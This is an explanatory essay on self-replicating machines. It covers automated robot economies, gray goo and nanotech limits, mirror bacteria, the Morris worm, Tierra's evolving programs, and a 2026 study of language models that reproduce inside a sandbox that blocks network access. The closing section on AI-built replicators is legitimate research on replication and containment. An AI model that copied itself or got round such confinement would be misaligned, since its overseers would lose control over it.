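In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, claimed that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus would be the first von Neumann machine. He wrote on the social network X that it would be able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet* points out that he did not explain how the robot would fit into SpaceX's plans for exploration.

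In June, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating probe. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) reports this exchange and adds that a probe would have to extract raw materials, contain a factory and solve problems by itself. Musk did not explain in his reply how it would do these things.

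Robots and solar panels are only part of a self-replicating factory. NASA's lunar design also needed a chemical plant, a fabrication plant and a separate plant for electronics. A thousand Optimus robots on Mars could assemble another one if they had motors, batteries and chips, but however many robots there were, they would first have to build mines, refineries and chip plants to make those parts. People have built all of these on Earth, so a robot with human skills could perhaps do the same, given enough tools and time. Musk's claim depends mostly on how skilled the robots become.

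Present robots are far from that level. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These useful skills are not evidence that a robot could run a mine or repair another robot without help. Developers still train many such systems on recordings of people operating machines by remote control.

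Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes robot production in August 2026 as "near zero" compared with the tens of millions of units an automated economy might make. But Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell its full-size humanoid, Optimus, for $20,000.

According to Binder, the main obstacle is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Remote manipulators under human control have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, and have also built structures underwater and performed surgery. Binder infers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, could operate such machines as well, but thinks current AI is not close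 to this. The manipulator examples also come from jobs that a person could not do on the spot, where it hardly mattered if the machine was slow or expensive. They show that machines can do skilled work when they are well controlled, but not that machines could match a factory worker's speed.

### An economy that copies itself

Forethought, a research organisation, argued in its 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* that the number of robots could grow exponentially without any robot building a copy of itself. Some could dig ore while others made steel, motors and chips, and others assembled robots. The group as a whole would be a replicator made up of specialised robots.

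Existing industry is already close to full closure, but it cannot make workers, who are in effect its vitamin part, and new factories are of little use without them. According to Binder's calculations, this is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, while most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, factories could make their own workforce, and far more of their output could go into growth.

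An economy of self-replicating machines grows fastest when it keeps its different products in balance. Suppose an economy contains only robots and machine tools, and one robot with one machine tool can make either two robots or one machine tool a year. The economy starts with three of each. If one robot makes robots and the other two make machine tools, there are five of each after a year. If the economy continues in these proportions, it grows by two-thirds every year and doubles in about 16 months. If two of the three robots had made robots instead, there would be seven robots after a year but only four machine tools, so three robots would be idle.

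Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy with many products. Binder applied this method to the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and to tables of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. By this calculation, a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly once a year. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

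The cost of robots matters little to this result, because robots and computer chips make up a small share of what the economy would produce. If they accounted for 2 per cent of the cost of doubling the economy, making them ten times as expensive would raise the total cost by only 18 per cent. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour would also pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it works day and night, provided it works as fast as the person and needs no expensive maintenance.

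Binder's estimate has a firmer basis than the lunar factory's replication time, which was only a trial value, because Binder used records of real industries and assumed no new technology. The 2017 production methods suit human workers, so robots could probably improve on them, though the calculation leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out. The main uncertainty is whether AI and robots can do all the work, which the tables cannot show.

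The calculation also starts from an economy of continental size, where closure is much easier to achieve than with a 100-ton seed. A yearly doubling time for American industry therefore doesn't show how fast a shipload of Optimus robots could reproduce on Mars.

Even on Earth, growth would start slowly, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and construction workers. Factories might also employ more people for a while.

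*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by the Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, divides the process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human labour. The second brings autonomous replicators, which are robots and factories that can expand without human workers. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build products atom by atom. The paper also discusses a case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits that natural resources would set. Weekly doubling for a year would multiply output about 4.5 quadrillion times, so it would have to end within months. It would also require technology that nobody has, whereas Binder's yearly doubling requires only existing production methods and AI that can carry them out.

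### What would slow the growth

Some jobs may prove very hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But this works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task required experienced chip-plant technicians, for instance, labour would run short much sooner.

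Raw materials appear to be a weaker constraint. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large increase in its costs would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but their effect on the climate would limit their use. At today's costs, an economy that relied instead on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double.

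Owners might also spend more on consumption. Binder estimates that if they reinvested half of what the economy produced, it would double every 20 months. The goods available to people would double at the same rate, so growth would not have to lower living standards for long.

Some economists expect a far smaller effect. Binder cites an analysis by a Nobel laureate that put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1 per cent over ten years, and objects that it is based on AI staying roughly at its 2023 level. The two estimates are hard to compare because they are based on very different kinds of AI, and Binder measures physical output instead of GDP. If sufficiently capable AI took twenty years to arrive, Binder's estimate would be wrong as a forecast for the next ten, but the growth calculation could still be right.

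Governments could slow the process by refusing permits, land or grid connections. Binder accepts this but thinks a complete stop is unlikely, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. A ban in one American state would move the factories to another. If the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would also have to prevent every other country from acquiring the technology. This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last, but growth could still be far below the maximum, since many countries could allow robots and still approve new power lines slowly.

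### What the owner would gain

Early automation would give a country a large advantage over its rivals. The table below compares two countries that have equal industrial output at first and grow at the same rate, but one starts growing earlier. Each figure is the leader's output divided by its rival's. The last row shows a doubling time of 25 years, roughly the pace of modern economies.

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | Two-year lead | Five-year lead |
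|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 20 months | 1.2 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 25 years | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The advantage stops growing in relative terms once the rival automates too, if both reinvest the same share of their output. If they don't, it keeps growing. In ten years, a country whose output doubled every year would grow 1,024-fold, while one whose output doubled every 20 months would grow 64-fold. Binder therefore expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make to stay competitive.

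Davidson and MacAskill consider whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a fifth of the world's industry would have to quadruple its output to match the other four-fifths, even if they did not grow. At the maximum rate, this would take two years. But judging by electricity generation in Binder's model of the transition, the first quadrupling would take about six years. That is long enough for other countries to build their own robots, or to threaten the leader while they are still strong enough.

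Military strength depends heavily on industrial capacity. Binder argues that a state with an automated economy could produce more of every kind of weapon than its rivals without defence workers, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could then become stronger than a much larger one if it had enough raw materials and energy.

The owner could also gain power over people at home. Governments have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this has helped keep rulers accountable. A government that got its income and its army from machines could ignore its citizens more easily, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it was already a stable one, and it still depends on its citizens' work and taxes,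 a dependence that full automation would remove.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage. Such a regime could be slower to develop AGI but still overtake its rivals in industry. One plausible reason is that it could reinvest faster by holding down consumption and overriding local objections to new factories.

Competition could lead owners to put nearly everything their machines produce into building more machines, as the mutant replicator did in the earlier example. A small group could then end up with more industrial and military power than everyone else, even if no machine mutated or disobeyed its instructions.

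The NASA team's generation limit and remote power switch would not help much either, because in this case the owner wants the growth to continue. Rivals could withhold components that the leading country cannot make, such as advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. This would work only until that country built the missing industries, which would probably be one of the first jobs it gave its robots.

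## Gray goo, or replicators that consume the biosphere

In the gray goo scenario, microscopic machines escape from a laboratory, or somebody releases them, and they turn plants, animals and bacteria into more machines without anyone directing them. The physicist Freeman Dyson warned in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote, that self-reproducing machines offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster" if people used them unwisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler named the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He used the name to emphasize that machines able to wipe out all life might still be less interesting than crabgrass, even though they would be superior in the evolutionary sense.

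### Drexler's arithmetic

Drexler's replicator is built around an assembler, a device that holds reactive molecules in position and so builds objects a few atoms at a time. He estimated that the arm, a simple computer and the other parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, as Freitas and Merkle quote him, the machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, so one replicator becomes

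2^36 = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion. If they consist mostly of carbon, they weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total. But the doubling continues, and by Drexler's reckoning they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two.

Drexler imagined these replicators in a bottle of chemicals and pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before then. The calculation assumes that every machine always has enough energy and the right molecules, that waste heat never builds up, and that nothing attacks or obstructs the machines. *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a slower design that needs about 28 hours per copy. After ten hours there would still be only one replicator, and the population would take 69 days to reach 10^18.

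Drexler's bottle example illustrates exponential growth. Elsewhere in the book, he warns that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Such machines would have to get their chemicals from leaves, soil and flesh, which is much harder than absorbing them from a prepared solution.

### How heat limits the speed

Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory, made the first detailed estimate of how fast this could happen. His paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) calls the process "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems. The programmer Hal Finney had doubts about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them.

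Freitas estimates the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon. A machine built of diamond-like carbon could use living things as both raw material and fuel. Ordinary rock is much less vulnerable because it contains little carbon and hardly any usable energy. Freitas thinks a replicator able to digest living matter would need at least 70 million atoms and perhaps 100 seconds to make each copy. With no other limits, its descendants could use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

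Replicators that drifted on the wind from a single site would take about a month to reach the whole planet. With a million evenly spaced release sites they would need only 40 minutes, so the time needed to spread would hold back an accident much more than a planned attack. Shortages of particular elements would also slow replicators down. Existing designs for diamond-like machines contain so much sulphur that collecting it from the environment could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer could probably choose other materials.

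Heat is a more general limit. Chemical work gives off waste heat, and the Earth gets rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. If *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvins, Freitas's model allows the replicators to release

*P* = (2.8 × 10^7)*T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10^17 watts

where the last term is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. For a warming of 4 °C, from 281 to 285 kelvins, *P* is about 10^16 watts, roughly a thousand times the power that humanity used in 2000. Freitas assumes that the replicators give off 100 megajoules for each kilogram they process, or 5 × 10^23 joules for the whole biosphere. Dividing this by *P* gives about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 20 months.

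The table shows his results for other temperatures. The last column assumes machines that waste a thousand times less energy.

| Average surface temperature | Warming | Time at 100 MJ/kg | Time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 4 °C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 39 °C | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 92 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The 20-month estimate is probably too long, even if the rest of the model is right. Freitas takes Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished product but multiplies it by the mass of the whole biosphere, only 23 per cent of which could become replicators. Correcting for this reduces the total energy to about 1.2 × 10^23 joules and the time to between four and five months. Freitas's own estimate that burning all living matter would release only about 10^23 joules also supports a lower total.

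The efficiency of the machines matters even more. Drexler thought that careful design might in theory reduce the waste to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, at which point heat would hardly be a limit. Freitas replies that nobody has a design nearly that efficient. After billions of years of evolution, living things still use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they take from the air, and a machine able to digest all kinds of biological material would probably be inefficient.

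Heat also does little to slow the early stages. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until the Earth's average temperature reaches 27 °C. By then they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. If they were already spread around the world, a single machine's descendants could reach that mass in under three hours. The last 17 doublings, which would consume the rest of the biosphere, would take about seven months.

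### Speed, stealth and defence

Satellites could detect fast-spreading replicators by their heat. Slower ones could escape satellite detection, but would need many years to consume the biosphere, during which people could find them by sampling soil, water and air. Plants would also grow back. Freitas estimates that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere every year to outpace this regrowth.

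Some replicators might multiply elsewhere before they attacked living things. Freitas considers machines that feed on methane under the seabed. He expects they would warm the water noticeably once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes together. Others might build themselves from rock using sunlight, but even under ideal conditions they would take 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere.

Airborne replicators are a harder case. Freitas describes solar-powered dust that builds itself from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, copies itself about every 46 minutes, and blocks out the Sun in two days. Present instruments could detect a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, but only three and a half hours before full darkness. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final density, but because the machines multiply exponentially,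 this would give only about 14 hours' warning.

Once the machines shaded one another, they would stop multiplying exponentially, and Freitas calculates that they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere. He proposes a defensive fleet of tiny, non-replicating robots that drag fine nets through the air. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes, start from a million sites and need a day for each sweep. Nobody could build it in 14 hours, so it would have to be ready in advance.

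Like the NASA team's predators, the defending robots would have to destroy replicators faster than the replicators multiply. If a defending robot can disable a replicator in a hundredth of the time the replicator needs to copy itself, a defending force with a hundredth of the replicators' mass can keep the number of replicators steady. However, an attacker could secretly build up a large population of replicators, then order them to stop copying and start destroying. To catch such a population early, Freitas imagines about 10^21 monitoring robots, which would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. They would occupy only 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, but making them would require the same technology that created the threat.

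Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough for an effective defence. For the airborne machines, at least, this depends on defences that nobody has built. He recommended infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, research on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological replicators that forage for themselves. He thought an accident very unlikely, because designing a machine that can eat the biosphere would take long and deliberate effort. He considered much simpler machines that feed on tyre rubber and road asphalt to be possibly the greatest near-term risk. These materials have a uniform composition and plenty of energy, and traffic would spread the machines.

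### Joy's call for relinquishment

Freitas was responding partly to *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an April 2000 article in *Wired* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could replicate. The damage from a replicator can grow far beyond the original act, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large government programmes, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and a small group with the right knowledge might be able to misuse them.

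Joy did not expect defences to solve the problem. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He therefore wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies and some kinds of research. He cited as precedents the American decision to abandon biological weapons, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. He acknowledged that a ban on nanotechnology would be harder to verify, because the same research had both civilian and military uses.

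Freitas and Merkle replied that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They expected a ban to fail and to slow mainly the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also considered the technologies inevitable, and *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) recommends ethical guidelines and oversight rather than relinquishment. The precedent Joy cited partly supports them, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

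But Freitas's proposed moratorium was itself a form of relinquishment, limited to machines that forage in the wild. The disagreement was therefore largely about how much research to give up. The campaign group ETC went furthest, calling for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, according to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007). That would have stopped work on coatings and catalysts, which cannot copy themselves. A narrow ban gives up much less and would let responsible researchers keep working on defences, though it would still need inspectors.

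### Factories in place of free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler had come to regard gray goo as a distraction. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that making useful products does not require a replicator that can live in the wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) calls systems that do not replicate themselves a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture at the molecular scale.

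A free-living assembler would have to carry its own computer, instructions, power supply and chemical plant, most of which would be idle at any moment. As in ordinary industry, many specialised machines in a factory can share this equipment while a conveyor carries parts between them. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposes a relatively large, self-contained factory of this kind under central control. Output could still grow exponentially if each factory made the parts for others, but none of the machines could move about or gather its own supplies outside the factory.

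Such a factory seems unlikely to turn into gray goo by accident. A copying error might make it produce faulty parts or stop working, but to live in a forest it would need to find food, break down thousands of unfamiliar substances, sort the results and get rid of the waste. One mutation could not provide all of these abilities, and most of the changes required would be useless without the others. Accidental goo is therefore a serious possibility only if somebody first builds a machine that can nearly survive in the wild.

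Somebody might build runaway replicators on purpose, even if a better manufacturing method existed. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow such replicators, but expected people to invest in other weapons, which would be easier to build. Gray goo would also make a poor weapon for most states, since it would consume the attacker's own country. This would not deter a group that wanted to destroy everything, or a government that overestimated its ability to contain the replicators. Drexler was more worried about competition between states, and complained that talk of goo had diverted attention from it. A country with molecular factories could produce ordinary weapons in enormous numbers, which is the danger Binder describes for automated industry in general.

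### Whether assemblers are chemically possible

All of these arguments assume that assemblers can work. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that they cannot. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where a bond forms, and an assembler would need a tiny finger to control each of them. Smalley objected that the fingers are themselves made of atoms, so there isn't room for that many. He added that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one often couldn't be released in the right place.

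In the same issue, Drexler (2001) predicted in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* that tiny robots would transform manufacturing. In a later exchange with Smalley, he replied that his design has no such fingers. The arm holds one reactive molecule and presses it against the right spot, and the surrounding atoms then behave as they would in any other reaction. The force can help drive reactions that would otherwise be unfavourable. As Freitas and Merkle point out, Drexler never claimed that assemblers could build everything that could exist. Drexler also cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make a limited range of materials, and asked what chemistry would replace theirs in a dry machine.

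Experiments have since weakened the case for outright impossibility. In 2003, physicists at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. In 2017, chemists at the University of Manchester reported a molecule with a movable arm that can build any one of four products. But neither device can make the parts of another like itself, and Drexler's arithmetic requires a million reliable operations per second. An assembler that places one atom at a time could make only one mistake per billion placements if its billion-atom copies were to average one error each.

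Official bodies have mostly treated the question as remote or unresolved. The Royal Society concluded in 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. According to Freitas and Merkle, the US House of Representatives voted in 2003 for a review that would cover self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible manufacturing method. That study, published by the National Research Council in 2006, found that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. Regulators paid more attention to nanoparticles, the tiny grains already present in some products. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes their effects on health and the environment as the only issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming.

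Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. As of October 2026, no general-purpose assembler exists, let alone one that can copy itself and operate in the wild, which makes gray goo a remote danger for now. The lack of an assembler doesn't settle the dispute between Drexler and Smalley, because few laboratories have tried to build one and none has shown that it can't work.

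### What bacteria show

Bacteria are the best evidence that microscopic replicators are possible. They copy themselves from simple nutrients, and the fastest take about twenty minutes, close to the replication time Drexler proposed. If a bacterium and its descendants kept dividing at that rate, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but no microbe has multiplied on that scale in more than three billion years of microbial life.

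Rapid growth requires rich food. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo points out that bacteria depend on the food web around them. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that replicators probably have to give up speed to become more general. Some photosynthetic bacteria are simpler than lichens and need only light, air, water and minerals, but they usually take hours to divide, which fits his broader point. Szabo also doubts that experience with cells carries over to diamond-like machines. Cells can use a vast range of large molecules, while rigid carbon parts may allow so few designs that none of them would be a working replicator.

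Viruses, predators and competitors also limit microbes. They evolve along with the microbes, and any species that becomes abundant is a good source of food for something else. A machine made of diamond-like carbon might escape this check because nothing alive could digest it. That no microbe has consumed the biosphere is therefore good evidence that food and energy limit replicators, but weaker evidence that other organisms would stop an artificial one.

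Freitas and Merkle find it reassuring that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years and use many of them to make food. Most of these are familiar species with known natural enemies. But a replicator can do enormous damage without coming close to consuming everything. An Asian fungus that reached North America around 1900 killed several billion chestnut trees within about fifty years, because the trees had little resistance to it. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria slowly changed the whole planet by adding oxygen to the air.

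The nearest modern counterpart to gray goo is mirror bacteria, artificial cells whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about them in the journal *Science*. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise many molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The bacteria could not use much of the food that natural bacteria eat, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and a photosynthetic version could make its own food. The scientists feared deadly infections in people, animals and plants, which would be a catastrophe even if most of the biosphere survived. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and recommended that nobody create them.

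## Computer programs that copy themselves

Self-copying programs have the longest record of any artificial replicators. Barricelli's self-reproducing numbers date from the early 1950s, and computer viruses from the 1970s. Unlike the lunar factory or the machines in the gray goo scenario, these programs exist, and people have watched them multiply, mutate, compete and die out, in some cases over thousands of generations.

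Self-copying programs replicate easily because the computer supplies nearly everything they need: energy, blank memory that can hold any pattern, and a mechanism that copies whatever the program tells it to. In a 1967 article summarised in *More Recent Developments*, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called everything that a replicator needs from its surroundings its *Rahmen*, or frame. The more complicated the frame has to be, the less autonomous the replicator is. A self-copying program needs a working computer, and therefore also the power station and chip plant that the computer depends on.

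Self-copying programs cannot show whether a machine could refine ore, make its own bearings or copy itself within a year. They are better evidence about population growth and inheritance, such as how a population outgrows its limits or how a mutation spreads, though the rules of the simulated world still affect the results. Cotler and colleagues designed an automaton that can compute but cannot host replicators. They also proved that any automaton able to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension can host replicators. A result from one simulated world may therefore not hold in another, or for physical machines.

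### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit judgment that upheld his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread widely but to use so little computer time that nobody would notice it.

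Two things should have limited the number of copies. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there, and it normally went ahead only if the reply was "no". Shutting down a computer also killed any copies on it, and operators typically did this every week or two. However, Morris expected programmers to protect their computers by making them falsely reply "yes", so he set the worm to copy itself anyway at every seventh "yes".

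The court found that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. A simple calculation shows how little room for error he had. Suppose that every computer within reach already has a copy, so that every reply is "yes". If each copy makes *a* checks a day and lasts *L* days before a shutdown, it leaves on average

*aL*/7

new copies. The population stops growing only if this number is 1 or less, which means that a copy can make at most seven checks in its whole life. If it lasts ten days, that is less than one check a day. A worm that made one check an hour would leave about 34 new copies, and the total would grow nearly 30-fold every day until the computers could no longer cope.

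Ignoring a smaller fraction of the "yes" replies would have slowed this growth without necessarily stopping it. If the worm had ignored one "yes" in seventy, a copy making hourly checks for ten days would still have left more than three others. Always obeying the reply would have prevented the pile-up, but it would also have let anyone keep the worm out with a false "yes", which Morris wanted to prevent.

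Many computers crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. According to the GAO (1989), the auditing agency of the US Congress, many sites disconnected themselves from the network, which helped in the short run but made it harder to pass on repairs. Programmers had eliminated the worm at most sites by the evening of 4 November. It had not destroyed any files, and the main harm was lost computer and staff time.

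Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, and the summary page for GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) gives "up to 6,000". The full report is more cautious. It states that nobody had made an official estimate and traces the figure to press accounts, which reportedly took an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and applied it to the whole Internet. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) puts the Internet at 60,000 host computers, a tenth of which is 6,000. But other sites did not all have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The evidence supports only "a few thousand". The Harvard researcher estimated the total cost at between $100,000 and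 $10 million.

### Tierra

The Morris worm multiplied without evolving. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, described computer worms and viruses in general as capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution". Almost any random change to ordinary computer code stops the program from working. Ray wanted programs that could evolve, so he built Tierra, a simulated computer with a machine language designed to tolerate mutation.

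Tierra's language has only 32 instructions. Ray calculated that the language of Core Wars, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory, has about 10^11 if the numbers inside its instructions are counted as part of them. Tierra also avoids exact addresses. To jump to another part of its code, a program gives a short pattern, and the computer searches nearby memory for the matching one. The jump can therefore still work after a mutation changes the program's length.

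Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The memory usually held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 copies of it, so the programs soon had to compete for space as well as processor time. Ray deliberately introduced mutations by making the simulated processors commit occasional errors. Without these errors, the programs would have filled the memory with identical copies.

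Some of the mutants were shorter programs that had lost the ability to copy themselves and survived as parasites. A program in Tierra can write only in its own block of memory and in the space for its offspring, but it can run instructions that belong to its neighbours. The parasites used their neighbours' copying code, so they had less code of their own to duplicate. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that some hosts then evolved immunity to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways to get round it. Later, hyper-parasites used the parasites' activity to reproduce themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors came to reproduce only in cooperating groups, which cheats then invaded.

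Programs also became more efficient, by a factor of 5.75 within a few hours in some runs. One improvement was loop unrolling, a technique that human programmers also use. A program that copies several instructions on each pass through its copying routine spends less time starting new passes.

Ray did not design any of the parasites, which makes Tierra good evidence that replicators can come to exploit one another even if their ancestor could only copy itself. But his rules made exploitation easy, because a parasite needs only to find a matching pattern nearby, whereas a robot would have to take physical control of another robot's workshop. Although Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, *More Recent Developments* reports that no artificial system has yet kept on evolving as nature does. After an initial burst of activity, such systems tend to settle into a more or less stable state.

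Ray chose a simulated computer partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in the language of a real computer might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. Outside the simulation, Tierra's programs are only data, like the text in a word processor, and cannot run. They depend on the simulated processor much as a lunar factory might depend on chips from Earth.

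### Language models that reproduce

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether such models could reproduce and evolve. Most of the experiments used tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights.

In the first method, the model outputs the text of a computer program, which Hintze calls the genome. The program builds a new model and trains it to output the same text, so the genome serves both as instructions and as material to copy, as in von Neumann's design. The new model has to reproduce the text from memory, one character at a time, with some randomness in each choice, and its mistakes are the mutations. Surrounding software, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the programs, collects the new genomes, and blocks access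 to the network and to other models' files.

Hintze followed the first ancestor for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Of these 60 offspring, 43 had exact copies of the genome. The other 17 had mutations that left them unable to reproduce, which is consistent with Ray's point about brittle code. Hintze then added comments to the genome, which a computer copies but does not execute. One mutation changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment. All 20 offspring of that mutant inherited the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

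An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the original genomes and ran the experiments, while Hintze reviewed the code and checked the results. Hintze also asked nine leading models and 25 smaller ones to write a genome. Five of the leading models and two of the smaller ones wrote one that worked for at least two generations. These replicators still needed a capable designer, though an AI model could fill that role.

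### Selection and drift

The first ancestor copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze designed one that copied itself poorly. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines that determined the model's size and how it trained. Mutations in these lines could change how well it copied itself without breaking the program. A population of 100 such models then competed for 16 generations. Each model had the same amount of computation and used part of it to train itself and the rest to produce offspring.

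By the end, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the settings. The ancestor produced 24 offspring, 2 of them exact, while a model with both mutations produced 25, 21 of them exact. Selection therefore greatly improved fidelity but hardly changed the number of offspring. Since this was a single population, the result shows that such an improvement can happen, but not how often it would.

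In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents only by how few resources they used to replicate. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Fast copying helps a lineage only if the copies work, and an experimenter or factory owner who rewards speed alone can destroy the whole population.

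Hintze followed single lineages, choosing the better offspring at each step, because following larger populations for hundreds of generations would have taken too much computation. Each lineage carried something besides its copying code.

| What the lineage carried | Did selection depend on it? | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story | No | 300 | The story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters, and its meaning drifted |
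| 100 facts | No | 300 | The model could answer 84 of the 100 questions |
| A controller for a simple game | Yes | 107 | The score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 |

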